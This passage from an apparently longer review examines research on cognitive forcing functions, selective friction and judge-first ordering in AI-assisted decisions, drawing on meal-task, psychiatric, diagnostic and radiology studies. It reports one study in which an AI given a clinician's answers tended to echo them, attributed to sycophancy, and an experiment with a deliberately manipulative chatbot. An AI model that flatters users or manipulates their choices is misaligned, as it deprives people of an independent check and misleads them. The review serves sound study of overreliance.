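Need for Cognition is a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People who score high tend to seek out more information and process it more deeply, so Buçinca and colleagues worried that cognitive forcing functions would mostly help people who were already good at the task. Participants answered four questions from the standard questionnaire, and the researchers split them into two groups at the median score.

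Overall, high scorers found the right ingredient in 67% of cases, compared with 44% for low scorers. The effect of cognitive forcing on each half depends on the measure.

| When the AI was wrong | High scorers: explanations → forcing | Low scorers: explanations → forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient | 8% → 29% (significant) | 9% → 26% (significant) |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | 77% → 57% (significant) | 50% → 37% (not significant) |
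| Both choices right | 2% → 11% (significant) | 3% → 6% (not significant) |

High scorers improved clearly more than low scorers at getting both choices right, and their overreliance on the wrong ingredient fell by 20 points, compared with 13 for low scorers. The two groups improved nearly equally at finding the right ingredient, by 21 points for high scorers and 17 for low scorers. Across all questions, the forcing functions made no significant difference for either half of the participants.

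The paper's conclusion that forcing benefited high scorers more is therefore weaker than it sounds. It rests mainly on changes that were significant in one half of the sample but not the other, which can happen even when the true effects are equal. Comparing the two halves directly, using rough calculations from the published statistics, suggests that chance could easily explain the difference on either measure, and the experiment was too small to settle the question.

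Surprisingly, the table shows that with explanations, people who enjoy thinking followed 77% of the wrong suggestions, while the others followed only 50%. The others followed fewer because they more often chose a third ingredient that was also wrong (38% of these cases, compared with 16%), not because they were more sceptical. Overreliance is a weak measure in this respect when there are more than two options, since people can score well on it by making different mistakes.

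When the AI was right, forcing may have reduced accuracy more for low scorers than for high scorers. The same calculation as before puts low scorers' accuracy on those questions at about 57% with explanations and 50% with forcing, compared with 85% and 81% for high scorers. These estimates are even rougher than the ones for the whole sample, but they suggest that before imposing forcing on people who dislike effortful thinking, an organisation should check how it affects their use of good advice as well as bad.

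In their ratings, high scorers trusted the forcing designs significantly less than the explanation designs (3.56 against 3.89) and were less keen to use them (3.44 against 3.75). Low scorers' ratings did not differ significantly between the two. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who dislike effortful thinking might therefore benefit from stricter forcing and still accept it. They did not test this, and if low scorers miss out on more good advice, stricter forcing could make them less accurate.

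### Hullman's doubts

In an April 2022 blog post, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman admitted that results like these disappointed her, both in research on AI advice and in fields such as misinformation and computer security. She wanted to ask, "All you have to do is interrupt people to improve their decisions?" She thought her reaction was partly unfair, since the problems matter and a simple solution is still a solution. But she also had serious doubts about how much researchers can learn from such experiments.

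Her main worry was that making people stop and think might prevent bad decisions only because they weren't trying to decide carefully in the first place, in which case the experiment measured inattention. The meal task is open to this objection. Participants earned a flat $2.50, plus a $3 bonus for the top performer in each of three batches. They took about 15 minutes on average to answer 26 questions and fill in the questionnaires, which is less than 35 seconds a question. A nurse choosing a drug dose might start out more careful and so have less to gain from a pause.

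Participants without AI came from the same pool and had the same weak incentives, yet they found the right ingredient in 49% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 8% for people who saw its suggestion and explanation. General carelessness can't explain that gap. Seeing the suggestion made people do worse, and the forcing functions partly reversed this. Buçinca and colleagues point out that experts making critical decisions also take mental shortcuts, but the experiment included no experts, so it doesn't show whether experts with more at stake would respond the same way.

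Hullman also thought the harder problems are those in which people do think carefully but start from mistaken beliefs. Forcing can do little to correct those beliefs. In the meal task, participants missed the highest-carbohydrate ingredient more than half the time even without misleading advice, and waiting 30 seconds would not have given them any more knowledge of nutrition. People can overrule an AI reliably only if they know enough to recognise a better answer, or if the explanation gives them the missing fact.

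She was also concerned that a story about a small nudge with a big effect hides differences between people, who may be thoughtless for different reasons and react differently to an interruption. The comparison by Need for Cognition was meant to find such differences, but with about 100 people in each half, it could detect only large ones.

In a comment under the post, she suggested that forcing is most useful as a baseline. It gives an estimate of how much people improve just by paying attention, so researchers can test whether a more elaborate design does better. Without that baseline, they may credit a new explanation with an improvement that any interruption would have produced.

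The 2021 experiment has no baseline for measuring the effect of explanations within the forcing designs, because all three designs included one. Participants who had to wait may have used the time to study the photograph and then ignored the explanation, or they may have read the explanation more closely when it appeared. To find out, the researchers would have needed another group that waited 30 seconds and then saw the suggestion without an explanation.

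## Later tests of forcing functions and friction

Later experiments have only partly supported the 2021 result. In other tasks, some cognitive forcing functions helped people catch an AI's mistakes and others made no measurable difference. Systems that add friction or hold back advice only in selected cases have done better. But the most detailed evidence for them comes from experiments in which the software was given advance information about when the AI was wrong.

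### Explanations with gaps

A partial explanation gives some of the reasoning behind a suggestion and leaves the person to work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested partial explanations as a forcing function in two experiments. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation.

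Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Comparing partial with full explanations is the better test of forcing, because those two groups differed only in how much reasoning they had to supply themselves. Having to supply more made people worse at catching wrong suggestions. A full explanation of a route probably lets people check it quickly, while a partial one leaves out some of what they need.

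People who scored high on Need for Cognition gained more from the explanations, as they had on some measures in the meal task. De Jong and colleagues recommend partial explanations for fields such as medical diagnosis, where overreliance is harmful, but their results favour a full explanation wherever the system can provide one.

### A null result in psychiatry

Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing designs with 373 people who received AI recommendations while judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. None reduced the bias the recommendations introduced, according to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026). The failure was clearest among people low in Need for Cognition.

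Forcing may have helped more in the meal task because people who thought longer could spot the AI's mistakes by looking at the photograph. Nobody can check a forecast of violence that way. The null result does not rule out a small benefit, but it is a reason not to assume that forcing will work for decisions of this kind.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI tools write a plan before starting a long task, and the user can approve it or ask for changes. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan help people notice its mistakes. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 214 people reviewed a GPT-4o plan and the resulting draft for each of five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or finding themes in product reviews. Three of the five plans contained a planted error: one had a wrong step, one lacked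 a necessary step, and one included irrelevant steps.

| Group | People | What they did before their final judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 60 | Clicked "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Picked a step and identified what the AI had assumed in it |
| What-if | 50 | Picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed |
| Both | 59 | Answered the assumptions question, then the what-if question |

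Participants then wrote feedback on the output, which the researchers used to measure overreliance and underreliance.

Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group, highest in the what-if group, and in between in the control group. Only the difference between the assumptions and what-if groups was significant, and the published effect size implies it was at most about 20 percentage points. The experiment therefore suggests that the assumptions question works better than the what-if question, but not that either works better than no question. Underreliance did not differ significantly between the groups.

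The control group may have been unusually careful. Its members rated how ready each output was, had to write feedback on it, and knew that good feedback could earn them a bonus. Ordinary users have less reason to look for faults, so a question might help them more. But the test favored designs that made people suspicious, because only two of the five outputs were sound. At that proportion the break-even ratio is 0.67, so a remedy could increase underreliance more than it reduced overreliance and still improve accuracy.

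The paper's two analyses of accuracy also give opposite results. In the main text, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback. In an appendix that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the same group has the lowest accuracy, at 33%, compared with 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if group. The appendix also reverses the effect of the tasks, so people appear more accurate on flawed plans than on sound ones. The adjusted analysis may have counted mistakes as successes, which would explain both reversals. If so, it supports the assumptions question, but the paper gives probabilities of both 0.002 and 0.33 for what appears to be the same comparison with the control group. The result is too uncertain for designers to rely on until the analysis is corrected.

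Participants' ratings did not reliably match the questions' effects. They rated the combined version significantly more helpful than either question alone, yet it did not significantly reduce overreliance. People who answered a forcing question reported slightly more critical thinking than the control group, but chance could easily explain the difference.

Twelve other people tried both questions and the control version while thinking aloud. Six preferred the assumptions question, four the what-if question and one the version without questions. One participant began by skimming a draft, unsure how to check it. After reading the assumptions question, this person returned to a particular step, where the AI seemed to have assumed it had information that was not in the source material. A good question can evidently direct attention to a flaw, but the what-if question also made people study the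 plan, and the group that received it accepted the most mistakes.

### The arithmetic of selective friction

These designs add the same friction to every recommendation. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues suggested saving friction for cases where it is likely to help. In their meal task, it produced an estimated gain of 19 points when the AI was wrong and a loss of about 5 when the AI was right, so using it selectively could improve results considerably.

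Now suppose the system interrupts people only when it suspects a mistake. It flags a share *h* of its wrong recommendations and a share *f* of its right ones. The gain shrinks in proportion to *h* and the loss in proportion to *f*, so the remedy breaks even when:

points gained on flagged wrong advice / points lost on flagged right advice = a/(1 − a) × f/h

If the system flags wrong recommendations at four times the rate of right ones, the break-even ratio falls to a quarter of what it was. The table applies this to an AI that is right 90% of the time, assuming that forcing has the same gain-to-loss ratio as in the meal task, 3.8.

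| When the system interrupts | Wrong advice flagged | Right advice flagged | Decisions interrupted | Break-even ratio | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9 | −2.6 points |
| At random | 20% | 20% | 20% | 9 | −0.5 points |
| On weak suspicion | 40% | 20% | 22% | 4.5 | −0.1 points |
| On good suspicion | 60% | 15% | 19.5% | 2.25 | +0.5 points |
| Only on mistakes | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0 | +1.9 points |

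Interrupting people less often limits the harm, but interruptions produce a net gain only if the system is more likely to flag wrong recommendations than right ones. The more accurate the AI is, the larger this difference must be. Assuming the interruptions affect people in the same way, a system whose AI is right 90% of the time must be at least 2.4 times as likely to flag a wrong recommendation as a right one. The minimum rises to 5 times at 95% accuracy and 26 times at 99%.

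A system could also choose between showing advice plainly, showing it with a forcing function and withholding it. Let *q* be the chance, from 0 to 1, that the AI is right about a particular case. The averages from the meal task imply the following accuracy, in per cent:

- without advice: 49 − 9q
- with advice and a forcing function: 27 + 40q
- with advice and an explanation only: 8 + 64q

Showing the advice plainly gives the highest accuracy when *q* is above about 0.79. Forcing is best between about 0.45 and 0.79, and withholding the advice is best below about 0.45. These exact boundaries apply only to this task, rest on rough averages, and assume that people react to advice the same way regardless of how hard the case is. The order should hold more widely, because little friction is needed when advice is usually right, and showing advice that is usually wrong does more harm than good.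 The threshold for withholding advice should be higher for users who do the task better on their own.

A rule like this needs the AI's confidence estimates to be calibrated, meaning that the AI is right in about 70% of the cases where it reports 70% confidence. Suppose it reports 90% confidence for a group of cases but is right in only 60% of them. The system would show its advice without a forcing function, and people would be right about 46% of the time, compared with 51% with one.

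The confidence estimates must also differ between good and bad recommendations. An AI that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide when to interrupt. Even with more informative estimates, the system would miss mistakes the AI made with high confidence.

### Learning when to withhold advice

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) built a system that gives advice only when it is likely to improve the person's decision. In a large experiment, people made significantly better decisions with it than with systems that gave advice on a fixed basis. They also responded more positively to the advice they received, perhaps because it came when they needed it.

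Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, let an algorithm work out what to show and when. Participants read about a fictional person's health, goals and preferences, then chose the better of two sets of exercises. Someone who wanted to become more flexible, for example, might do better with pilates and yoga than with running and rope skipping. The software could offer one of four kinds of support:

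- no help
- an explanation without a recommendation
- a recommendation with an explanation
- a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation

The researchers first collected answers from 142 people who received a largely random mixture of these. They then sorted the answers into 64 types of situation, according to what the question was about, whether the AI was right, and the person's Need for Cognition, starting knowledge and record on similar questions. Reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from the results of earlier actions, gave each kind of support a score *Q* in each situation. For the version that aimed only at immediate accuracy, the update was:

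new Q = old Q + α(r − old Q)

Here *r* is 1 if the person answered correctly and 0 if not, and α controls how far each result moves the score *Q*. After many updates, *Q* approaches the share of people who answered correctly with that kind of support in that situation. The software picks the kind with the highest score. The learning is "offline" because it uses answers that people have already given, so the researchers could inspect the rule before anyone used it.

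The resulting rule mostly showed recommendations with explanations when the AI was right, and mostly withheld help or showed it only if people pressed the button when the AI was wrong.

The researchers tested the rule in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. In both, people were significantly more accurate with the rule than when they got a recommendation and explanation on every question. This was true for people high and low in Need for Cognition. The second experiment also included a random mixture of the four kinds of support, which did significantly worse than the rule, so the benefit came from the timing of the help rather than its variety.

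Some groups outperformed the AI. In the first experiment, people high in Need for Cognition scored 75% with the rule, compared with 59% for people alone and 71.4% for the AI. In the second, people low in Need for Cognition scored 77%, compared with 73.3% for the AI. Both leads over the AI were significant in the researchers' tests. But each was only about four points, the published standard errors are three points, and a different half of the participants beat the AI each time. The evidence that the rule improves on constant advice is stronger than the evidence that it produces complementary performance.

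The main limitation is that the researchers told the software whether each recommendation was right, instead of having it estimate the AI's uncertainty. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic. With two options, a system given this information could score 100% without a person by replacing each wrong recommendation with the other option. The experiments therefore show how much withholding bad advice could help if the system could identify it perfectly. A deployed system would sometimes misjudge which recommendations were wrong, so the benefit would be smaller.

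Even with perfect flags, participants could have done much better. If people high in Need for Cognition in the first experiment had accepted all of the AI's right answers and done as well as unaided people on the other questions, they would have scored about 88% instead of 75%. Withholding bad advice doesn't stop people from rejecting good advice. The software also hid most of the AI's mistakes, so participants did not have to get better at telling good advice from bad.

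The rule also used each person's record on similar questions, which the experimenters could update after every answer. In a hospital, the correct diagnosis may not be known for weeks, so a system would take much longer to learn where a doctor needs help. Buçinca and colleagues warn that employers could misuse a measure such as willingness to think, and argue that workers should decide what the software tracks.

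### What the button did

The same data help explain the effect of on-demand advice, one of the original forcing designs. When people had to click to see the advice, those low in Need for Cognition did so 21% of the time, compared with 52% for those high in it. Requiring a single click was enough to keep the first group from seeing most of the advice, whether good or bad. Some of the reduction in overreliance may therefore come from people not seeing the recommendation, rather than from thinking about it more carefully.

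In the second experiment, people low in Need for Cognition learned more from explanations without recommendations than from recommendations with explanations, as measured by a later test without help, but they also made significantly more mistakes when the AI was wrong. This second finding is more awkward for the theory behind forcing, since explanations without recommendations should make people think by leaving them to reach the answer themselves. In the first experiment, how much people learned had almost no correlation with how much they overrelied on the AI.

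The explanations were true but could mislead. For example, when the person wanted flexibility, participants might read that running would make the most of the intensity that person could manage. A participant could think carefully about that fact and still choose the wrong exercises. Buçinca and colleagues also offer a simpler possibility, that participants read a favourable statement about one exercise as a recommendation. Either way, effort alone did not stop participants from being misled by plausible explanations.

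### Warnings from a second AI

A separate system can also decide when to interrupt. AI Watchdog, a browser tool that Poonsiriwong and colleagues built, monitors chatbot conversations for manipulation, such as flattery or favouring a brand. Its detector is imperfect, so it is closer to real conditions than a rule with access to the correct answers. In an experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that manipulated them at set points.

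Some participants received a warning from an animated dog when the tool detected manipulation, while others learned about manipulation tactics beforehand. Each approach had one version that only invited people to reflect and another that required a response.

| Group | Followed manipulative recommendations |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 71.7% |
| Warning at the time | 53.7% |
| Warning at the time, with a required written response | 63.0% |

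The warning without a required response significantly reduced compliance, but the warning with one and both versions of the advance briefing did not. The two kinds of warning did not differ significantly. With an average of 30 people in each group, the experiment could not show that writing a response did harm, but it also gives designers no reason to require one.

Participants rarely recognised the manipulation, even when they resisted it. When asked to flag manipulative messages, 80% flagged none, and the warnings did not significantly increase their awareness afterwards. They may have become warier in general without identifying the problem. The compliance figures cover only manipulative recommendations, so they do not show whether people also rejected good ones. If compliance fell for both, the warnings could still fail the break-even test.

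### When the prompts keep coming

Friction has to keep working after people get used to it. The closest parallel is research on computer security warnings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, which used brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments. People responded less to warnings the more often they saw them, a process known as habituation. Varying the warnings' appearance slowed the decline.

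In another study that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, people often disregarded messages that interrupted them mid-task, but did so much less when the messages came at a quieter moment. This is a problem for cognitive forcing, which has to interrupt people while they are deciding. Temporarily blocking a risky action may help. In a third study, designs that did this made people two to three times more likely to make an informed choice.

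*Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites research suggesting that forcing functions can make automation bias worse, including through "alert fatigue" among physicians. A doctor who has dismissed many pointless alerts may also dismiss an important one.

Selective friction should reduce this problem by producing fewer prompts. Suppose someone reviews 200 recommendations a day from an AI that is right 90% of the time. A 30-second pause on each would take 100 minutes. With the "good suspicion" flags in the earlier table, there would be 39 pauses, taking about 20 minutes in total, and 12 of them would concern real mistakes. If the AI improved to 99% accuracy and the flags stayed equally good, there would still be about 31 pauses a day, but only about one would concern a mistake, so the person would have good reason to expect each pause to be a false alarm.

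People can also stop using the tool, though the support for this is one researcher's opinion rather than a measured rate. The researcher, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, says that users of consumer products typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, even when the effort would improve their decisions, but expects professionals in fields such as healthcare and law to tolerate more friction.

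The forcing experiments were too short to measure habituation. Ghosh and colleagues' participants reviewed five plans in about an hour. In Buçinca and colleagues' larger experiment, people typically finished all 33 questions in about 14 minutes, and only 15 of the questions could come with AI support. Someone supervising an AI coding agent that asks permission before each command could see more than 15 prompts in an afternoon. To learn whether people still think about the prompts after a month, researchers would have to include known mistakes throughout that month and track how many of the mistakes people catch and how much good advice they reject.

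## Clinicians who judge before or after seeing the AI's answer

In one of the forcing designs in the meal experiment, people answered before they saw the AI's suggestion. Researchers have since tested the same order on doctors and other professionals. Judging first usually makes people follow the AI less, whether its advice is right or wrong, and most of the experiments did not show that it made them more accurate.

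### Two possible anchors

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first figure or opinion one meets and adjust too little. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) cites two patients with fever whom doctors diagnosed with COVID-19 during the pandemic, though both had tick-borne infections. The doctors had seen so many COVID patients that the disease had become their starting point. An AI's suggestion can have the same effect. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" before looking at an X-ray may search for signs of pneumonia and stop after finding some.

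In a judge-first order, the doctor records a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Any conflict between the two is then a reason to look again. An experiment with trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026), supports this idea. The paper also describes a danger of judging first, that people become committed to their first answer and reject good advice that contradicts it.

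Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) note in *Who Goes First?* that people might defend a first answer because they have already put effort into it and because they tend to look for evidence that confirms it. They also cite research in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret afterwards, even though reversing had improved the outcome. Having doctors judge first may therefore anchor them to their own answer instead of the AI's, which helps only if their answer is the better starting point or if forming it helps them evaluate the AI's advice.

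### Trained doctors and planted errors

A trial in Pakistan shows how much wrong AI advice can harm the diagnoses of doctors who know about the risk. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the 2025 trial of 44 doctors, who had all completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

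According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for the plausible diagnoses they named, the evidence they cited for and against each one, their final diagnosis, and the next steps they proposed. Doctors who received the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. The gap in first-choice diagnostic accuracy was larger, at 18.3 points. Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

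These averages cover all six cases. If the errors lowered doctors' performance only in the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points.

The trial included no doctors without ChatGPT, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none. All the doctors had been trained, and the training may have prevented some of the damage, as training about errors did in the flight simulator. The trial also did not test whether it matters if doctors judge before or after seeing the advice, because they could read the recommendations whenever they liked.

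In a follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained doctors all worked with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that were wrong in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, beside each recommendation, a traffic light based on the average rating from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the data are compatible with a gain of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The traffic light is a selective warning of the kind discussed in the previous section, and the gain did not depend on doctors judging the case before seeing the AI's answer.

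### Both orders in one diagnostic trial

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors who judged before seeing the AI's answer with doctors who judged after. In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, doctors with access to GPT-4 had scored no better than doctors without it, and well below GPT-4 on its own. The team suspected that doctors were not using a general chatbot effectively, so they wrote instructions that gave the conversation a fixed structure.

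Seventy doctors, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Doctors in the AI-first group pasted each case into the AI system and read its diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. Doctors in the judge-first group answered using ordinary references such as PubMed and Google, then pasted in the case along with their answers. After reading the AI's analysis, they could revise their answers.

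The AI also wrote a synthesis that listed each candidate diagnosis, showed whether the doctor, the AI or both had proposed it, and gave a short critique. Doctors in the judge-first group saw the synthesis immediately after the AI's analysis, while those in the AI-first group could choose whether to see it. Both groups could then question the AI.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary references | 75% |
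| Judge first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups with AI did significantly better than doctors with ordinary references. Neither did better than the AI alone, which had a median score of about 90%. It might have scored higher, because graders counted only the first three of its seven suggested next steps, and nobody had told it to list the best ones first.

The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a two-point advantage for judging first to an eight-point advantage for seeing the AI first. The AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which are the parts of the score that would most affect a patient. However, the test for this result appears to have treated every case as independent, although each doctor contributed about four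 cases, so it probably overstates the certainty.

The trial cannot show which order leads to more overreliance, because the researchers planted no errors and did not report separately how doctors responded to right and wrong suggestions. The AI alone scored 12 points higher than doctors with ordinary references, so anything that made doctors follow it more would tend to raise their scores. An advantage for the AI-first group would therefore not necessarily mean that its members judged the advice better.

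The study does show that doctors who judge first can still change their answers. The figure for ordinary references comes from the judge-first group's initial answers, so the researchers could see what changed after the AI's analysis. On a four-point scale for the final diagnosis and next steps, scores rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. The published changes add up to 102 points gained and 13 lost. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the gain may have come from simply looking at the case again.

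Doctors may also have made less effort at first because they knew they would get a second chance. That seems unlikely, because doctors with ordinary references had a median score of 74% on the same cases in the earlier trial, where they had no second chance.

### An AI that has read the doctor's answer

In the judge-first group, the AI was supposed to analyse the case independently. It was instructed to do this before considering the doctor's answers, but those answers were already in the conversation. After a team member noticed signs in the transcripts that the answers had influenced the AI, Everett and colleagues compared 29 analyses from each group, matched by case.

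| The AI's analysis included all of the doctor's | AI had not seen the doctor's answers | AI had seen them |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| Next steps | 24% | 52% |

The sample is small and the researchers had not planned the comparison, but the gap for diagnoses is too large to attribute to chance. One likely cause is sycophancy, language models' tendency to agree with their users. Training can produce this tendency by rewarding answers that people like.

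An AI that tends to repeat the doctor's diagnosis is less useful as a check on it. Suppose a doctor is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and an independent AI would give the right diagnosis in 18 of those. If the AI instead repeats the doctor's diagnosis half the time, it will correct only nine of the mistakes. When it repeats a mistake, the doctor will see an apparent second opinion that supports it. Everett and colleagues measured overlap between lists of possible diagnoses, not changes in the AI's top choice, so it is unknown how many corrections were lost. The repetition may still explain part of the judge-first group's lower score.

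*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) also concerns this influence, which, according to its title, can make the AI's advice better or worse. It includes a prompt under which the AI offers to take in the clinician's assessment before starting its own "independent" analysis. It would be safer for the software to send the AI only the case, save its analysis, and then add the clinician's answer. That would make the AI's first analysis independent regardless of how well it follows instructions.

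### Radiologists who rarely revised

Fogliato and colleagues tested the two orders several years earlier and got very different results. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's verdicts from the start. The other eight recorded their own verdicts on each image before seeing the AI's, and could then change them.

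The radiologists who judged first made 10,560 decisions and changed only 70 of them. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer about 5% of the time. Their final answers were therefore almost the same as they would have been without the AI, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

The display made it possible to measure how much the AI influenced the radiologists who saw its answer first. It showed the AI's confidence in each finding and added a red triangle if this was at least 60%. These radiologists reported 20% of findings just below the cut-off, at 55% to 59% confidence, and 48% of those just above it, at 60% to 65%. After allowing for the general effect of higher confidence, Fogliato and colleagues estimated a jump of 24 percentage points at the cut-off.

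The triangle caused only part of that jump. The judge-first group also showed a jump, of 11 points, even though its members answered before any triangle appeared and seldom changed their minds. Findings just above the cut-off must therefore have been somewhat easier to see, or more often present. Subtracting those 11 points leaves 13, which is a better estimate of the triangle's influence on radiologists who saw it from the start.

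Seeing the AI's answer first mostly affected how often radiologists reported less serious findings. When the AI marked a finding that was not critical, the AI-first group reported it 76% of the time and the judge-first group 65%. For critical findings, which need immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. The radiologists may have examined the X-rays more carefully when an animal's life could depend on the answer.

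Overall accuracy was 91% in the AI-first group, 90% in the judge-first group and 94% for the AI alone. Only about 7% of the findings were present, so answering "absent" every time would have scored 93%. A more useful comparison covers only the findings experts were least likely to disagree on, because the researchers could be most confident about the right answers there.

| | AI first | Judge first |
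|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 38% | 34% |
| Underreliance | 4% | 6% |

Judging first reduced overreliance by four percentage points and increased underreliance by two. With an AI that is right 94% of the time, the reduction would have to be nearly 16 times the increase to break even, so judging first would lower radiologists' accuracy by about one and a half points. With so few radiologists, both differences could be due to chance, but there is no evidence in the figures that the judge-first group was better at recognising the AI's mistakes.

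Radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's answer were also less inclined to ask for help. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not marked, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 9% of cases, compared with 22% for those who saw the AI's answer first. These rates are uncertain because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. If the difference is real, judging first may leave people more confident in their own answers when a second reader would be most useful.

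### Why some people revise and others don't

The doctors in Everett's study and the radiologists in Fogliato's had different reasons to reconsider their answers. The doctors received a written critique of their reasoning, and could add a diagnosis they had not thought of without admitting that their other diagnoses were wrong. The radiologists saw only a mark and a percentage, and changing an answer meant reversing a yes-or-no decision. They also had 33 decisions to make for each X-ray, which left little reason to reopen any one of them.

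The best result for judging first comes from *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, by Yin, Ngiam and colleagues. Doctors made diagnoses without AI, with AI advice shown alongside the patient's information, or with AI advice shown after they had made an initial diagnosis. Those who judged first were the most accurate, and those without AI were the least accurate. The judge-first doctors examined the patient's information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. They were also better at telling right advice from wrong, and gained more from good advice that contradicted them.

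Participants in that experiment had to think aloud. Explaining each step may have made them consider the AI's reasons more carefully than they would have in silence, so the same order could have less effect in an ordinary clinic.

Judging first does not guarantee that people will notice bad advice. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists occasionally gave up a correct diagnosis after reading an AI's incorrect suggestion. Lay participants in Cao and colleagues' skin-lesion experiment did so often. They all answered first, but when they were right and the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer in 46 of 86 cases (53%). The published totals imply that they switched at a similar rate, about 52%, when they were wrong and the AI was right.

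The participants' accuracy still rose from 53% to 67%, though they would have scored 80% by always accepting the AI's answer. Recording a first answer gave them something to compare with the advice, but when the two differed, they lacked the knowledge to tell which was right and had little besides the AI's confidence to go on.

### The price in time

The evidence is mixed on whether making two decisions instead of one takes longer. Fogliato's radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray in either order. Everett's judge-first doctors averaged 688 seconds per case, against 631 for the AI-first group, but the difference was not significant. When six judge-first doctors who had not followed the procedure on every case were excluded, the judge-first average rose to 723 seconds, about 15% longer than in the AI-first group.

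The drawback may depend on how rushed people are. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) gave lay people logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for a sick alien by applying a set of rules to its symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but weaker one, worth half a point, 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some of them had two clocks, one counting down the session and the other counting down a recommended minute for each puzzle.

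| | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Accepted wrong or weaker recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clocks, AI first | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| No clocks, judge first | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Clocks, AI first | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Clocks, judge first | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Without the clocks, the two orders did not differ significantly on any measure. With the clocks, judging first took 14 seconds longer and reduced overreliance by 15 points. Both differences were significant, but scores were about the same. Time pressure seems to have led people to accept the AI's answer to save time, and judging first made that shortcut less useful.

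By these figures, judging first adds about 23 minutes over 100 puzzles. The AI's recommendation is wrong or second-best in 40 of them, so a 15-point fall in overreliance means people accept six fewer of those recommendations, which works out to nearly four extra minutes for each one avoided. If only ten of the 100 recommendations were faulty and people behaved in the same way, it would be about 16 minutes. That could be well worth spending to avoid a serious misdiagnosis. But the average score rose by only two points, which could be chance, so people must have replaced some of the rejected recommendations with other mistakes, or rejected good advice as well.

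Fogliato's and Swaroop's results suggest that judging first mainly changes how often people's final answers match the AI's. Part of that change is lower overreliance, which was statistically significant in the rushed puzzles, but neither experiment showed a gain in accuracy. The doctors in Yin's study did become more accurate, so a gain is possible when people engage with the AI's reasons.

An employer could save time by using the judge-first order only for the people and cases that need it. Swaroop and colleagues found that participants who over-relied on the AI in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half. Among the half of participants who over-relied most, judging first raised scores on hard puzzles under time pressure from 55% to 70%. The other half scored about the same in either order on hard puzzles, and were faster with the AI first. The researchers found this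 pattern while exploring their data, so it needs a separate test.

People may also keep hurrying after time pressure ends. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clocks. Once they had worked against the clocks, they continued to work quickly without them. If clinicians respond the same way, they may still be less careful than usual in a quiet hour that follows a busy one.

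### Eye doctors on judging first

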